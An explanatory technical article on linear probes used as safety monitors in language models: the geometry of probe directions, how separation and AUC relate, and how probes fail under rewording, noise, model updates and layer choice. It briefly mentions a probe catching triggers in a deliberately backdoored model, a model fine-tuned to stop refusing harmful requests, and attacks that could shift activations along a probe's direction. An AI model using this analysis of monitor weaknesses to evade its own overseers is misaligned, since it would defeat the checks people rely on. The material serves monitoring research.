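# Why some linearly represented safety concepts are robust and others brittle

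## What is a probe for a safety concept, and how can it fail?

A linear probe is a small classifier that predicts a property of a text from the numbers a language model computes while processing it. For a safety concept, the property might be whether a request is harmful, whether a reply is deceptive, or whether a statement is true. Probes began as a research tool for finding out what neural networks encode, but developers and auditors now also use them as monitors, partly because they need little data and compute. Tsatsos notes in *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (2026) that a probe needs only a few hundred labelled examples to train and one matrix multiplication per text to run. Probes can also detect information that a model's output doesn't reveal. In *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of research on model internals, Barez,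 Wu and colleagues describe a simple probe that identified the inputs that triggered hidden misbehaviour in a deliberately backdoored model.

Some probes stay accurate when users reword their prompts, or when a developer compresses the model or trains it further, while others drop to little better than guessing. Explaining the difference requires some geometry, and it requires distinguishing several kinds of failure.

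### Activations, layers and directions

A language model splits a text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and turns each token into a list of several thousand numbers. The lists then pass through a stack of layers. Each layer has two parts: attention, which moves information between tokens, and a feed-forward network, or MLP, which transforms each token's list separately. Both parts add their output to the list they receive, so a running sum builds up from the first layer to the last. This sum is the residual stream. Leaving out some rescaling steps, Barez and colleagues write layer ℓ as

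h′ = h(ℓ−1) + Attention(h(ℓ−1))

h(ℓ) = h′ + MLP(h′)

where h(ℓ) is the residual stream after that layer. The numbers in it are the model's activations. Llama-3.1-8B, a mid-sized open model, has 4,096 of them per token at every layer, so each token corresponds to a point in a space of 4,096 dimensions. Most probes take one such point per text, either from the last token or averaged over several tokens.

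A single direction in this space can represent a concept only if the model encodes the concept that way. According to the linear representation hypothesis, an activation is roughly a weighted sum of directions, h ≈ α₁φ₁ + α₂φ₂ + …, in which each φ belongs to one concept and each α gives the strength of that concept in the text. The strong version of the hypothesis, which covers every concept a model uses, is false. For instance, some language models arrange the days of the week in a circle, which no single direction can capture. The weak version covers only some concepts. Lee, Canby and colleagues (2026) point out in *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* that this version can't be refuted, because a defender can always reply that a counterexample isn't one of the concepts it covers.

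Their remedy is to make the claim local. It becomes testable once the researcher names a model, layer, feature and dataset, and says how much error is acceptable. The result can depend heavily on how the feature is defined. One of their examples is OthelloGPT, a small network trained on moves from the board game Othello. Linear probes for telling black stones from white ones reached only 62% to 75% accuracy. On the same boards and network, probes for telling the current player's stones from the opponent's reached 99% at the fourth of seven layers.

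Safety concepts are open to the same problem, because the labels in a dataset define what "harmful" means. In XSTest, a set of 450 prompts that Tsatsos uses for training, the labels mark what a well-calibrated model ought to refuse. In OR-Bench, the set used for a second test, the labels come from an automated moderation process. Two probes for "harmfulness" may therefore detect somewhat different things. Under the local version of the hypothesis, a claim is robust if it still holds when one of the named items changes and the others stay fixed. The changed item can be the dataset, as in rewording, or the model, as in quantization (storing the model's numbers with fewer bits) and further training.

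### Two ways to find the direction

Suppose a researcher has 200 harmful prompts and 200 harmless ones. The simplest method is difference of means. The researcher runs all 400 through the model, records the activations at one layer, averages them within each class and subtracts:

w = μ⁺ − μ⁻

A new prompt's score is the dot product w·x, which measures how far its activation x lies along the direction w. A cut-off turns the score into a yes or no.

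Logistic regression converts the score into a probability, p = 1/(1 + e^−(w·x + b)), and adjusts the weights w and the offset b to minimise the total of −log p over the harmful prompts and −log(1 − p) over the harmless ones. With thousands of dimensions and a few hundred examples, many directions separate the training data perfectly, so researchers usually add a penalty on the length of w to single out one solution.

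The two methods agree when the activations within each class spread equally in all directions. They part when some other feature varies along a direction that is not at right angles to the concept's. Marks and Tegmark (2023), in *The Geometry of Truth*, prove that with unlimited data, and the same pattern of spread in both classes, logistic regression finds the direction

w = Σ⁻¹(μ⁺ − μ⁻)

where Σ is the covariance matrix within a class, a table of how much each dimension varies and which dimensions vary together. Statisticians call this the Fisher direction.

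In a made-up two-dimensional example, harmfulness moves activations by 2 units along the first axis. Prompt length, which is unrelated to harm, moves them along the diagonal (1, 1) with a variance of 1, and there is noise of variance 1 in every direction. The difference of means points along (1, 0), the direction of harmfulness. The Fisher direction points along (2, −1), about 27° away. Length also affects the second axis, so subtracting some of that axis cancels part of length's effect on the first. This makes the Fisher direction the better classifier on this data, though not necessarily on other data.

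### Separation, AUC and the effect of rotation

The unit is the separation d′ (read "d-prime"). Project every example onto the probe's direction, take the distance between the two class means, and divide by the spread within a class:

d′ = (m⁺ − m⁻) / s, with s = √((s₊² + s₋²)/2)

Here m⁺ and m⁻ are the mean scores of the two classes, and s₊ and s₋ are their standard deviations. A d′ of 2 means the class means lie two standard deviations apart.

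Most papers on probes report the AUC instead. It is the probability that a randomly chosen positive example scores higher than a randomly chosen negative one, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. If the scores in each class follow a bell curve, one quantity gives the other. Draw one score from each class and subtract. The difference also follows a bell curve, with mean d′·s. Its variance is s² + s², since the variances of independent quantities add, so its standard deviation is s√2. The positive example wins whenever the difference is above zero, which happens with probability

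AUC = Φ(d′·s / s√2) = Φ(d′/√2)

where Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal curve. The bell-curve assumption looks safe enough for most purposes. Ying, Hase and Kriegeskorte (2026), in *Comparing Linear Probes with Mahalanobis Cosine Similarity*, examined probe scores across three models and 24 datasets and found most of them close to normal, with the marked exceptions mainly in a dataset of sycophantic lies.

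In the prompt-length example, the difference of means has a d′ of 1.41 and an AUC of 0.84 on the original data, while the Fisher direction has a d′ of 1.63 and an AUC of 0.88. On new prompts that are all the same length, there is no length disturbance to cancel, and the order reverses, with an AUC of 0.92 for the difference of means and 0.90 for the Fisher direction. A probe tuned closely to the other features in its training data loses some of its advantage when those features change.

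The same tools show what happens when the concept's direction rotates but the probe stays fixed. Assume that both classes are round clouds with spread s in every direction, and that their means are d′·s apart. If the probe is at an angle θ to the line between the means, the gap between the means along the probe's direction is d′·s·cos θ. The spread along that direction is still s, so dividing the gap by the spread gives a separation of d′·cos θ.

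Now take two concepts, one with a d′ of 2 and one with a d′ of 4, and turn both.

| Rotation θ | AUC for d′ = 2 | AUC for d′ = 4 |
|---|---|---|
| 0° | 0.92 | 0.998 |
| 30° | 0.89 | 0.993 |
| 60° | 0.76 | 0.92 |
| 90° | 0.50 | 0.50 |

At 60° each concept has lost exactly half its separation. The first probe now performs poorly, while the second performs as well as the first did originally. So two equally disturbed concepts can look very different when judged by AUC alone, and an AUC near the top of its scale barely falls even when much of the separation is lost. One concept may seem more robust than another simply because it started with more separation.

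The cosine rule is a reference point rather than a forecast, because real activations do not form round clouds. Tsatsos found that probes reused on distilled models, which had been trained further on another model's outputs, kept somewhat more separation than the angle implied.

### When an angle misleads

The ordinary cosine between two directions gives every dimension equal weight. The data do not. In the 8,192-dimensional activations that Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026) studied in *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, fewer than 100 dimensions' worth of variation did most of the work. Two probes can disagree wildly in the thousands of remaining dimensions without any effect on their scores. The Mahalanobis cosine corrects for this by weighting with the covariance matrix Σ, here computed over all the test data, both classes together:

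cos_Σ(u, v) = uᵀΣv / (√(uᵀΣu) · √(vᵀΣv))

In plainer terms, it is the correlation between the scores that the two probes give to the same texts.

Suppose activations vary independently along two axes, with standard deviations of 10 and 0.1, so that Σ has 100 and 0.01 on its diagonal. The probes u = (1, 0) and v = (1, 1) are 45° apart, with an ordinary cosine of 0.71, but they give nearly the same scores. An activation at (12, 0.05) scores 12 on u and 12.05 on v, and one at (−7, −0.1) scores −7 and −7.1. Their Mahalanobis cosine is 100 / (10 × 10.0005), or 0.99995. The ordinary cosine between v and (0, 1) is also 0.71, but their Mahalanobis cosine is about 0.01, because v's scores depend mostly on the first axis and those of (0, 1) depend only on the second. If the concept lies on the second axis, replacing (0, 1) with v would give scores that mostly reflect something else.

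Ying and colleagues prove that an old probe's Mahalanobis cosine with the reference probe depends only on the separation the old probe achieves on the new data and the largest separation any linear probe could achieve on it. The proof assumes that the reference probe is the Fisher direction for the new data and that the two classes are equally large. This result explains why the cosine closely predicts how well truth probes transfer between kinds of falsehood. However, fitting the reference probe requires labelled examples from the new setting, and anyone who has those can measure the old probe's AUC directly.

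A more basic problem with comparing directions is that the cosine between them depends on the units of each axis, so a reported rotation means little without its coordinate system. Yao, Li and Liu (2026), in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action*, argue that a difference of means and a probe's weights are different kinds of object, although both are lists of numbers. The difference of means is a displacement, which measures how far activations move when the concept is present, while the weights turn an activation into a score. If one axis is rescaled so that its values double, the displacement on that axis doubles but the weight has to halve to give the same score, so the cosine between the two can change. The choice of units also matters when comparing two differences of means. Within one model, Tsatsos got cosines from 0.63 to 0.99 on raw activations, depending on which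 prompts went into the estimate, because a few coordinates with huge values dominated the rest. After dividing each coordinate by its standard deviation, the cosine settled near 0.82.

### Five failures and how to tell them apart

Two measurements distinguish most kinds of probe failure, and both need labelled examples from the new conditions. The first is the AUC of the old probe, unchanged. The second is the AUC of a new probe trained on some of these examples and tested on the rest.

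| Failure | Old probe | New probe | What identifies it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Collapse | AUC falls | AUC is low too | Separation d′ along the new direction |
| Rotation | AUC falls | AUC recovers | Cosine between the old and new directions |
| Threshold shift | AUC holds | AUC about the same | Error rates at the old cut-off |
| The probe read a correlate from the start | AUC falls where correlate and concept part | Depends on its training data | A test set that separates the two |
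| The concept is readable but unused | AUC holds | AUC holds | An intervention on the activations |

Collapse is the loss of the separation itself. Messenger (2026), in *Detecting Safety Training Modification in Language Models via Activation Analysis*, uses d′ (written σ) to look for it in open models with their safety training removed. Some of these models show much smaller gaps between harmful and harmless requests than ordinary chat models do. But the measurement is noisy. With 16 pairs of prompts per concept, the median 95% interval was 3.4 units wide, about as wide as the gap under study, and choosing the layer with the largest separation biases the result upward. Collapse also doesn't show that the model has stopped encoding the concept, because the information may have moved to another layer or taken a form that no single direction captures. Barez and colleagues list inferring a property's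 absence from a probe's low accuracy as a misuse of probing.

In rotation, the classes are still separable, but the old probe points in the wrong direction. The new probe's success rules out collapse, and the cosine shows how far the direction has turned. Messenger pairs the two measurements because some edits that remove a model's refusals leave the classes well separated and change only the direction between them. A low cosine with no loss of AUC is not a failure, since the direction may have turned into dimensions where the data hardly vary. Comparing differences of means is also safer than comparing the weights of two fitted probes because, as Tsatsos points out, two penalised fits can differ even where the underlying directions agree.

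Threshold shift is easy to miss because it doesn't change the AUC. Suppose harmless prompts score 0 on average and harmful ones 2, each with a standard deviation of 1. A cut-off at 1.64 flags 5% of the harmless prompts and 64% of the harmful ones. If an update to the model then raises every score by 1, the AUC stays at 0.92 because the order of the prompts is unchanged, but the same cut-off now flags 26% of the harmless prompts. If the update instead lowers every score by 1, the probe flags almost no harmless prompts but misses about three quarters of the harmful ones.

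In several settings, a probe's ranking of examples has held up while its cut-off failed. *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates* (2026) reports that after model updates, refitting the probe changed its AUC by a median of no more than 0.01, but the old cut-off no longer gave the false-positive rate it was set for. *What Do Compliance Detectors Read?* (2026) reports on compliance probes in 20 domains. Moving a probe to a new domain lowered the average AUC only from 0.952 to 0.943. A cut-off set for 5% false positives in one domain gave a median of 7% in others, but at least 26% in the worst twentieth of cases. *Investigating Linear Probe Robustness to Linguistic Register, Medical Specialty, and Corpus Shifts* (2026) concludes that rewriting medical questions in the style of a patient or a clinical note changes the scale of the scores but preserves the ranking.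 For one of the smaller models, however, the ranking also got worse, with AUC falling from 0.77 on textbook phrasing to between 0.67 and 0.73 on the other styles.

Choosing a new cut-off corrects only a threshold shift. *The Entanglement Wall* (2026) describes five probes with AUCs of 0.996 to 0.999 on a broad contrast between harmful and harmless prompts. On closely matched pairs, their AUCs fell to between 0.70 and 0.86, and the original cut-offs flagged at least 48 of the 70 harmless prompts. Choosing new cut-offs on the matched pairs still left error rates of 23% to 33%, because the probes ranked harmful prompts above harmless ones less reliably. The study leaves the cause open, but probes that had learned to recognise dangerous subjects rather than dangerous requests would produce these results.

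A probe can fail because it reads a correlate of the concept, something that accompanied it in the training data. This failure can appear without any change in the model. Marks and Tegmark demonstrated it deliberately by training probes to tell likely text from unlikely text and then testing them on truth. On statements such as "The Spanish word 'carne' means 'meat'", truth and likelihood are strongly correlated (0.95 in the largest model they tested), and the probes did well. On datasets where true statements tended to be the less likely ones, as happens when a "not" is inserted, they did worse than chance. Someone who saw only the first result could have mistaken them for truth probes. Another useful check is to compare the probe with a classifier that sees only the words of the prompt. If the classifier does as well, there is no evidence that the probe reads anything beyond the wording.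 Tsatsos found that probes beat such a classifier by 0.15 to 0.20 AUC on XSTest, whose harmless prompts deliberately contain alarming words, but by as little as 0.03 for one model on OR-Bench.

That leaves the concept which a probe reads correctly and the model does not act on. Lee and colleagues treat the formation of a representation and its use as separate claims, and no AUC, however high, bears on the second. Testing it means changing the activations and watching the output. One method, amnesic probing, deletes the part of the activation that lies along the probe's direction w:

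h̃ = h − (h·w / ‖w‖²) w

If the model's behaviour changes after the deletion, the deleted part mattered, provided the deletion did not also damage other features. If nothing changes, the result is ambiguous, because the model may hold the same information elsewhere. The opposite method is to add the direction, which Marks and Tegmark did to make LLaMA-2-13B treat false statements as true. They measured the effect on a scale where 0 means no effect and 1 means the model labels false statements "true" as confidently as it does true ones. With probes trained on statements about cities, the logistic-regression direction scored 0.13 and the difference-of-means direction scored 0.77, although the two probes classified the test statements about equally well. The difference-of-means direction from the likely-text data scored 0.70, even though it was a poor guide to truth.

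When a model represents a concept but doesn't act on it, whether the probe has failed depends on what the probe is for. Messenger describes a Llama model, fine-tuned to stop refusing, that complied with nearly every harmful request in the test even though its representations still largely separated harmful requests from harmless ones, along much the same direction as before. A probe on that model might still work well as a filter on incoming requests, but it would provide no evidence that the model would refuse the harmful ones.

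## Does a probe survive rewording and noise?

A probe can fail even if the model's weights stay the same. Users' typos and rewording change the text, and rounding adds noise to the activations. A developer may also change the definition of the concept by deciding that some borderline cases count as "harmful". Researchers have tested all three kinds of change, but some studies kept the old probe and others trained a new one after the change.

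### Typos, odd word order and translation

To find out how far a model's representation of truth depends on wording, Haller, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Knowledge is Brittle*, trained more than 2,000 classifiers, most of them on altered statements. The statements came from four datasets. True-False consists of short factual claims about cities, animals and similar topics. MMLU, OpenBookQA and TruthfulQA are sets of questions, and the researchers joined each question to one of its possible answers. They altered the text in five ways:

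- one to five random typos
- a stray punctuation mark every 25, 20, 15, 10 or 5 characters
- an inverted word order, as in "Much to learn, you still have"
- a negation, which flips the truth value
- machine translation into French or Spanish

They ran these through ten open models with 1 to 70 billion parameters, from the OLMo, Llama and Gemma families, and used three methods to separate true statements from false ones. Two of the methods, a linear probe and a small neural network, used the last token's activations. The third, P(True), asks the model whether the statement is correct and compares the probabilities of the two possible answers, without using the model's activations.

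For each alteration, Haller and colleagues trained a new probe on altered statements and tested it on others altered in the same way. A low AUC therefore points to collapse at that layer, not to rotation. To put all the alterations on one scale they used perplexity, which measures how badly a model predicts a text of N tokens:

PPL = exp(−(1/N) Σ log P(uᵢ | u₁ … uᵢ₋₁))

A perplexity of 10 means that the model's prediction of each token is about as uncertain as a choice among ten equally likely tokens. Text unlike the training data tends to have high perplexity.

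On the original True-False statements, all three methods reached an AUC of at least 0.96 with Llama-3.1-8B. The AUC fell as perplexity rose, both on this dataset and on the others. Typos, punctuation and inverted word order lowered the AUC roughly in proportion to the perplexity they added. Translation hardly raised perplexity, but it lowered the AUC more than that small rise would suggest. Some of the loss may come from damaged content rather than a fragile representation, because a typo in the name of a little-known city can make a statement impossible to judge.

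Negation did not worsen the performance of the activation-based methods. Earlier researchers had found that truth classifiers trained on plain statements often fail on negated ones. Haller and colleagues attribute that failure to the old classifiers rather than the model's representation, because a newly trained classifier succeeds.

### Do larger models hold up better?

Haller and colleagues summarised robustness as the slope of a line through AUC plotted against perplexity, where a steeper negative slope means a faster loss. For the Llama models on True-False, the slopes were:

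| Method | 3B | 8B | 70B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe | −0.49 | −0.46 | −0.98 |
| Small neural network | −0.45 | −0.43 | −1.53 |
| P(True) | −0.71 | −0.64 | −0.37 |

The largest model is the least robust when measured by its activations, even though its answers are the most robust. However, the slopes are hard to compare between models. The paper calls them standardised, but the 70B model's slope on MMLU is −5.30, and a slope standardised within its own regression can't be steeper than −1. The slopes probably reflect how much AUC a model loses per unit of perplexity. If the altered text has lower perplexity for larger models, the same loss of AUC gives them a steeper slope.

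Comparisons within one model avoid this problem, because all three methods share its perplexity scale. The linear probe degrades more slowly than P(True) in the 3B and 8B models, but more than twice as fast in the 70B model. The 70B model evidently still has the information to judge many altered statements that the probe can no longer separate. One possible reason is the choice of layers. Haller and colleagues tried the same six positions in nearly every model: layers 16, 20, 24 and 28, the eighth from the end, and the last. In a model with 80 layers, that leaves out the whole middle. They also chose the best layer on the original text and kept it for the altered text.

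The Gemma models have the flattest slopes, but most of their linear slopes are exactly 0.00, which may only mean that the probe never separated the classes. A probe that starts near chance can't get much worse, so Haller and colleagues left the 1B Llama model, whose AUC on unaltered text was only 0.59, out of their comparison of sizes.

The same two problems affect their comparison of MMLU topics. Virology, with a slope of −0.05, looks very robust, but its AUC started at only 0.59. World history, with a slope of −2.04, looks fragile, but its questions include long passages with low perplexity. Haller and colleagues conclude that familiar topics are not represented more robustly, because topics with low perplexity often had steep slopes. If the slopes are losses per unit of perplexity, part of that pattern could come from the measure itself. Their finding that representations were no more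 robust on questions the 8B model had answered correctly is better supported, since the AUC on those questions started higher but fell at least as steeply.

### Keeping the old probe

A deployed monitor uses a fixed probe rather than retraining it for each typo. The retrained AUC is roughly the best a fixed probe could achieve, and the fixed probe may do much worse if the direction also rotates. Adarsh, Maistro and Lioma found such rotation in *How Context Shapes Truth*. A model's truth directions with and without added context were roughly at right angles in early layers and closer together in the middle ones.

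The worst result for a fixed probe comes from *Linear Separability of Activation Representations after Supervised Fine-Tuning on Incorrect Responses* (2026), a study of models trained to give wrong answers. An honesty direction found with the original TruthfulQA questions had an AUC of at least 0.9997 on that kind of question. Its AUC fell to between 0.52 and 0.59 on paraphrases of 106 held-out questions across five model architectures.

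It isn't clear that the paraphrasing caused the failure. Swapping individual words did about as much harm as restructuring the sentence or translating it into another language and back (AUCs of 0.587, 0.593 and 0.579 for Llama-3.1-8B). If wording were the main problem, heavier rewrites should do more damage. The direction may instead have captured something specific to the questions used to find it. Other fixed probes have been far more robust to rewording, including the medical probes, whose ranking mostly stayed the same when textbook language was changed to patient language.

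### Changing one token

Harmfulness looks much more robust in a test by Li, Srinivas and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Adversarial Robustness of Concept Representations in Sparse Autoencoders*. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that rewrites an activation as a combination of a few features from a dictionary of many thousands, where each feature ideally stands for one concept. To test whether a tiny edit could change which features are active, Li and colleagues used a search algorithm to find the single replaced or added token that disturbed the features most.

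The attack worked. They compared the sets of most active features before and after the edit, and found that only about 20% to 30% of the original set remained when the aim was simply to change it. Then they checked whether linear probes on the model's own activations could still find the topic or tone of the text. Each probe had an accuracy of at least 90% on the original prompts. On 600 edited prompts per probe, the share of positive cases that it missed rose by these amounts, in percentage points:

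| Concept | Gemma-2-2B | Gemma-2-9B | Llama-3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful request | 2.3 | 0.8 | 0.0 |
| Business news | 1.8 | 0.4 | 0.0 |
| Positive sentiment | 4.5 | 1.5 | 2.3 |
| Art or humanities | 1.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |

Sentiment probes degraded most in all three models. One word can determine the sentiment of a short review, and replacing it may change the right answer, so the larger drop doesn't necessarily mean that models represent sentiment less robustly.

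The contrast between features and probes makes sense geometrically. If an edit moves an activation by δ, the probe's score changes by w·δ, which is small unless δ lies along w. The list of most active features can change much more easily because a small shift can push one feature below the cut-off and another above it.

These probes were not attacked directly, though. The search chose tokens for their effect on the autoencoder. An attacker targeting the probe could look for edits that move the activation along w, for instance through features that overlap the concept. Li and colleagues also report only missed cases, which would hide an upward shift in scores relative to the threshold.

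In a separate test, Li and colleagues used another language model to make 50 variants of each prompt, each with one word replaced by a synonym. Only 66% to 73% of the most active features stayed in place, even though the edits weren't designed to disrupt them. The study gives no probe results for these variants, so it doesn't show whether a harmfulness probe would still work on them.

### Adding noise to the activations

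Sahoo, Jain and colleagues (2026) claim in *I Can't Believe It's Not Robust* that a drift of about 1° can destroy a safety classifier. They took the last token's activations from two Qwen models on 10,000 online comments, scaled each vector to length 1, and trained a logistic-regression probe to detect toxicity. Then they added random noise to the test vectors, scaled them back to length 1, and ran the unchanged probe. They report that noise of σ = 0.02 cut the AUC from 85% to 50%.

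Whether that is a small disturbance depends on what 0.02 measures. Sahoo and colleagues describe it as 2% of the vector's length, which would indeed be an angle of about 1°. But their formula draws the noise from N(0, σ²I), so each coordinate receives its own random number with a standard deviation of 0.02. Independent contributions add up as squares, and over d coordinates the total length of the noise is about

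σ√d = 0.02 × √896 ≈ 0.60

for the model with 896 coordinates, and 0.64 for the one with 1,024. Random noise in so many dimensions is almost at right angles to the original vector, so the angle it produces has a tangent of about 0.60 or 0.64. That makes the drift 31° to 33°, not 1°. The paper's own signal-to-noise calculation multiplies σ² by 896, which fits the per-coordinate reading.

On the corrected scale, part of the study is reassuring. Noise below σ = 0.01, which corresponds to about 17°, lowered the AUC by less than 5%. The correction also makes the result easier to reconcile with *NoisyCoconut* (2026), which added noise to a model's hidden states and measured the accuracy of its answers. *NoisyCoconut* defines noise as a share of the vector's total length, and at 20%, accuracy stayed within 2% to 5% of normal. That noise is only a third as large as Sahoo and colleagues' σ = 0.02.

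Even with the larger angle, the collapse is steeper than simple noise should cause. Noise leaves the distance between the class means alone and widens the spread within each class, so the separation becomes

d′ / √(1 + kσ²)

where k depends on the probe's weights. An AUC of 0.85 corresponds to a d′ of 1.47. If σ = 0.01 lowers the AUC by no more than 5%, to 0.81, then k × 0.01² is at most about 0.42. At σ = 0.028, the first noise level in the main experiment, kσ² would be at most 3.3, and the AUC should still be about 0.69. Sahoo and colleagues measured 0.4975.

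Their results for directional drift are even stranger. They add one fixed vector, of total length σ, to every activation. This moves all the scores together, which is a threshold shift and should hardly affect the AUC. But they report that directional drift, like random noise and rotation, lowered the AUC to between 46% and 52% at full strength. Something other than the stated perturbation may have contributed, and the collapse needs to be replicated before anyone uses it to set a safety margin.

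The finding about confidence is more plausible. Average confidence fell only from 0.85 to 0.73, and the probe was highly confident in 72% of its errors. Logistic regression turns any score far from the cut-off into a confident answer. Noise can push a score across the cut-off and leave it just as far away on the other side, so average confidence is a poor way to detect that a probe is failing.

Sahoo and colleagues also conclude that instruction tuning makes toxic and harmless text about 20% harder to separate. They compared a 0.6-billion-parameter base model with a 4-billion-parameter tuned one, so the difference could equally come from model size. Random noise is also a doubtful substitute for a real update, because a real update shifts the representations of related texts in related ways. After the real updates described earlier, refitting the probe hardly changed its AUC.

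### Changing the definition

A truth probe needs some rule for statements that are neither true nor false. According to *The Trilemma of Truth in Large Language Models* (2025), ordinary true/false probes often confidently assign such statements to one class or the other. In *Representational and Behavioral Stability of Truth in Large Language Models*, Dies, Maynard and colleagues (2025) tested whether the choice of rule affects how a probe labels true statements. They trained a probe to separate true statements from everything else. Then they moved one group of "neither" statements into the true class, retrained the probe, and counted the true test statements that it no longer labelled true.

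One group was pure invention, such as "The city of Norminsk is located in Jamoates". Another came from well-known fiction and included the claim that Bikini Bottom, the home of the cartoon character SpongeBob, is in the Pacific Ocean. As a control, the researchers used random vectors with the same average and spread as real activations. Across 21 models, relabelling each group cost the following share of the true test statements:

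| Subject | Invented statements | Fictional statements | Random vectors |
|---|---|---|---|
| City locations | 0.7% | 2.1% | 1.8% |
| Medical uses of drugs | 2.7% | 1.7% | 2.7% |
| Word definitions | 4.1% | 4.2% | 3.9% |

The probe's boundary barely moves. Dies and colleagues argue that unfamiliar content disrupts it most, but the table gives little support for this, since meaningless vectors disrupted it about as much as invented statements did, and fiction disrupted it more for cities. An earlier version of the study, with sixteen models, put the loss for invented word definitions at 32.7%, compared with 4.1% in the later version, which is a reason not to rely on any single figure.

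The choice of probe matters more than the choice of statements. The small losses were measured with a probe that uses every token in a statement and learns separate directions for true, false and neither. When Dies and colleagues used a difference-of-means probe instead, relabelling the random vectors made it stop classifying 32% of the true statements about cities and 49% of those about drugs as true. Adding a batch of unrelated points to a class moves its mean towards them, which changes the probe's direction.

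The models' answers were less stable than the main probe. In the sixteen-model version, Dies and colleagues placed 100 of the relabelled statements before a question about a true statement. The models then no longer accepted 40% to 66% of the true statements they had accepted before. This is a harsher test than relabelling a probe's training data, because adding statements to the prompt changes the activations as well as the definition.

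### Is harmfulness more robust than truth?

Harmfulness remained almost as detectable after one-token edits, while true and false statements became much harder to separate after typos or translation. These results are hard to compare because both the edits and the measures differed. The harmfulness tests changed a single token, chosen to disturb something other than harmfulness, while the truth tests added up to five typos or translated the statement. Li and colleagues counted the cases that an old probe missed at a fixed cut-off, whereas Haller and colleagues measured how well a new probe ranked the altered statements. Toxicity is closely related to harmfulness, but its apparent collapse under noise of 30° or more is little evidence of how either concept would respond to rewording.

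Truth is robust to some changes. It survived negation when the researchers retrained the probe, and its boundary held when they relabelled fictional statements. To rank the two concepts fairly, researchers would need to test both with the same edits, on the same model and layer, using both the original probe and a retrained one, and report d′ as well as AUC for each.

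## How much does the answer depend on the layer?

The same concept can be represented quite differently a few layers earlier or later. Anything the model has to compute, such as whether a sentence matches a fact from its training data, can only appear after the layers that compute it. *Improving LLM Final Representations with Inter-Layer Geometry* (2026) summarises earlier research which found that lower layers tend to hold vocabulary and other surface features, middle layers sentence structure, and upper layers meaning.

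How early a concept becomes readable depends on how much processing the model needs to recognise it. *Rethinking Pivot Programming Languages in Code Language Models* (2026) reports that, in models trained on code, probes could identify the programming language at almost every layer, while the subject of the problem was most readable at or just past the middle layer. Bias probes in two small models often worked best at layer 1 or 2, which *When and Why Do Linear Bias Probes Fail?* (2026) attributes to individual words that gave the bias away. Harmful prompts can also be recognisable early. In *Harmful Intent as a Geometrically Recoverable Feature of LLM Residual Streams*, Llorente-Saguer (2026) fitted probes on 100 harmful and 100 harmless prompts in 12 small models. In three of the four model families, the AUC was above 0.92 from the early layers onward.

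Most researchers read concepts from layers near the middle of the model. The concept isn't fully formed in early layers, and the last layers increasingly serve next-token prediction. *Brain-Language Model Alignment* (2025) cites a comparison by Skean and colleagues in which middle layers outperformed final ones on 32 benchmark tasks, by up to 16%. The exact choice of layer often has little effect on AUC. In a sweep of three models, *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions* (2026) found that AUC differed by at most 0.04 between layers from three-eighths of the depth upward.

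### Truth at different depths

A high AUC at two layers doesn't mean that the probes read the same thing there. Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026), in *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, trained truth probes at every layer of four Llama and Gemma models, using nine kinds of statement. The factual statements all draw on the same knowledge of where cities are, so a failure on the harder ones can't be blamed on obscure facts. The main results are for Llama-3.1-8B, which has 32 layers:

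| Kind of statement | Example | Where truth becomes readable |
|---|---|---|
| One fact, plain or negated | Boston is not in Australia | Early to middle layers |
| Two facts joined by "and" | Paris is in France and Dortmund is in Germany | Early to middle layers |
| Counting over two cities | Exactly 2 of these are in France: Paris, Marseille | Early to middle layers |
| Counting over five or six cities | Exactly 2 of these five are in Germany | Late, and only partly |
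| Arithmetic | 37 + 15 = 52 | Much later than simple facts |

Probes trained on plain statements were almost perfect on such statements from layer 8. But in layers 4 to 10, the same probes had an AUC near 0 on negated statements, meaning they ranked nearly all the false ones above the true ones. By the middle layers, they worked on both kinds of statement.

A model with two directions, which Bürger and colleagues proposed in 2024, explains the reversal. Let τ be +1 for a true statement and −1 for a false one, and let p be +1 for a plain statement and −1 for a negated one. Leaving out everything unrelated to truth, the activation is roughly

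h ≈ τ·g + τ·p·q

where g is a general truth direction and q is one whose meaning flips with negation. In plain statements p is always +1, so a difference of means points along g + q. If g and q are at right angles, that probe gives a negated statement the score τ(‖g‖² − ‖q‖²). It is upside down where q is longer than g, useless where they are equally long, and correct where g is longer.

The measurements fit this pattern. At layer 7, q accounted for about 38% of the truth-related variance and g for about 9%. At layer 12 each accounted for about 33%, and by layer 16 g accounted for more than q. Bürger and colleagues had studied layer 12, so Poulis and colleagues argue that the earlier paper's two-direction picture describes a transition between early and late layers, not a fixed property of truth in language models. A researcher who tested only plain statements at layer 8 would therefore have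 seen no sign of the problem.

### Harder statements and explicit instructions

Probes mostly fail to transfer when checking a statement takes several steps. A probe trained on two-city counting had an AUC of about 1 on its own task and about 0.6 on five-city counting. Training a new probe on the five-city statements raised that only to about 0.75, so most of the loss is collapse rather than rotation. The drop came when the list grew from two cities to three, and adding more cities made little difference. With two cities, the model may be able to check whether both are in the named country without counting.

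Performance declines similarly on arithmetic. Probes trained on two-operation sums reached an AUC of about 0.65 on sums with three operations. Poulis and colleagues leave the comparison with the models' own accuracy to future work. Without it, a low AUC could mean either that the model represents the truth of a sum nonlinearly or that it hasn't worked out the sum.

Asking the model to judge a statement also changes the truth direction. When "Is the following correct?" came before the statement and "Answer:" after it, truth became readable at later layers, especially for arithmetic. The resulting directions had low cosine similarity with those from bare statements but high cosine similarity with those from other instructions to judge the statement. Probes trained on bare statements lost much of their AUC on arithmetic at the layers where its truth had first become readable without the instruction.

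The instruction also helped some probes transfer. In the Llama model, probes trained on arithmetic now worked almost perfectly on simple facts. In the Gemma models, the gain was mainly for probes trained on hard factual statements and tested on simple ones. When four random words replaced the question and "Answer:" stayed at the end, truth became readable at about the same depth as with no prompt, so extra tokens alone don't explain the changes.

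### The best layer is partly luck

Trying every layer and reporting the best one overstates how good it is. If a researcher estimates d′ from n examples per class, along a direction fixed in advance, the standard error is about

√(2/n + d′²/(4n))

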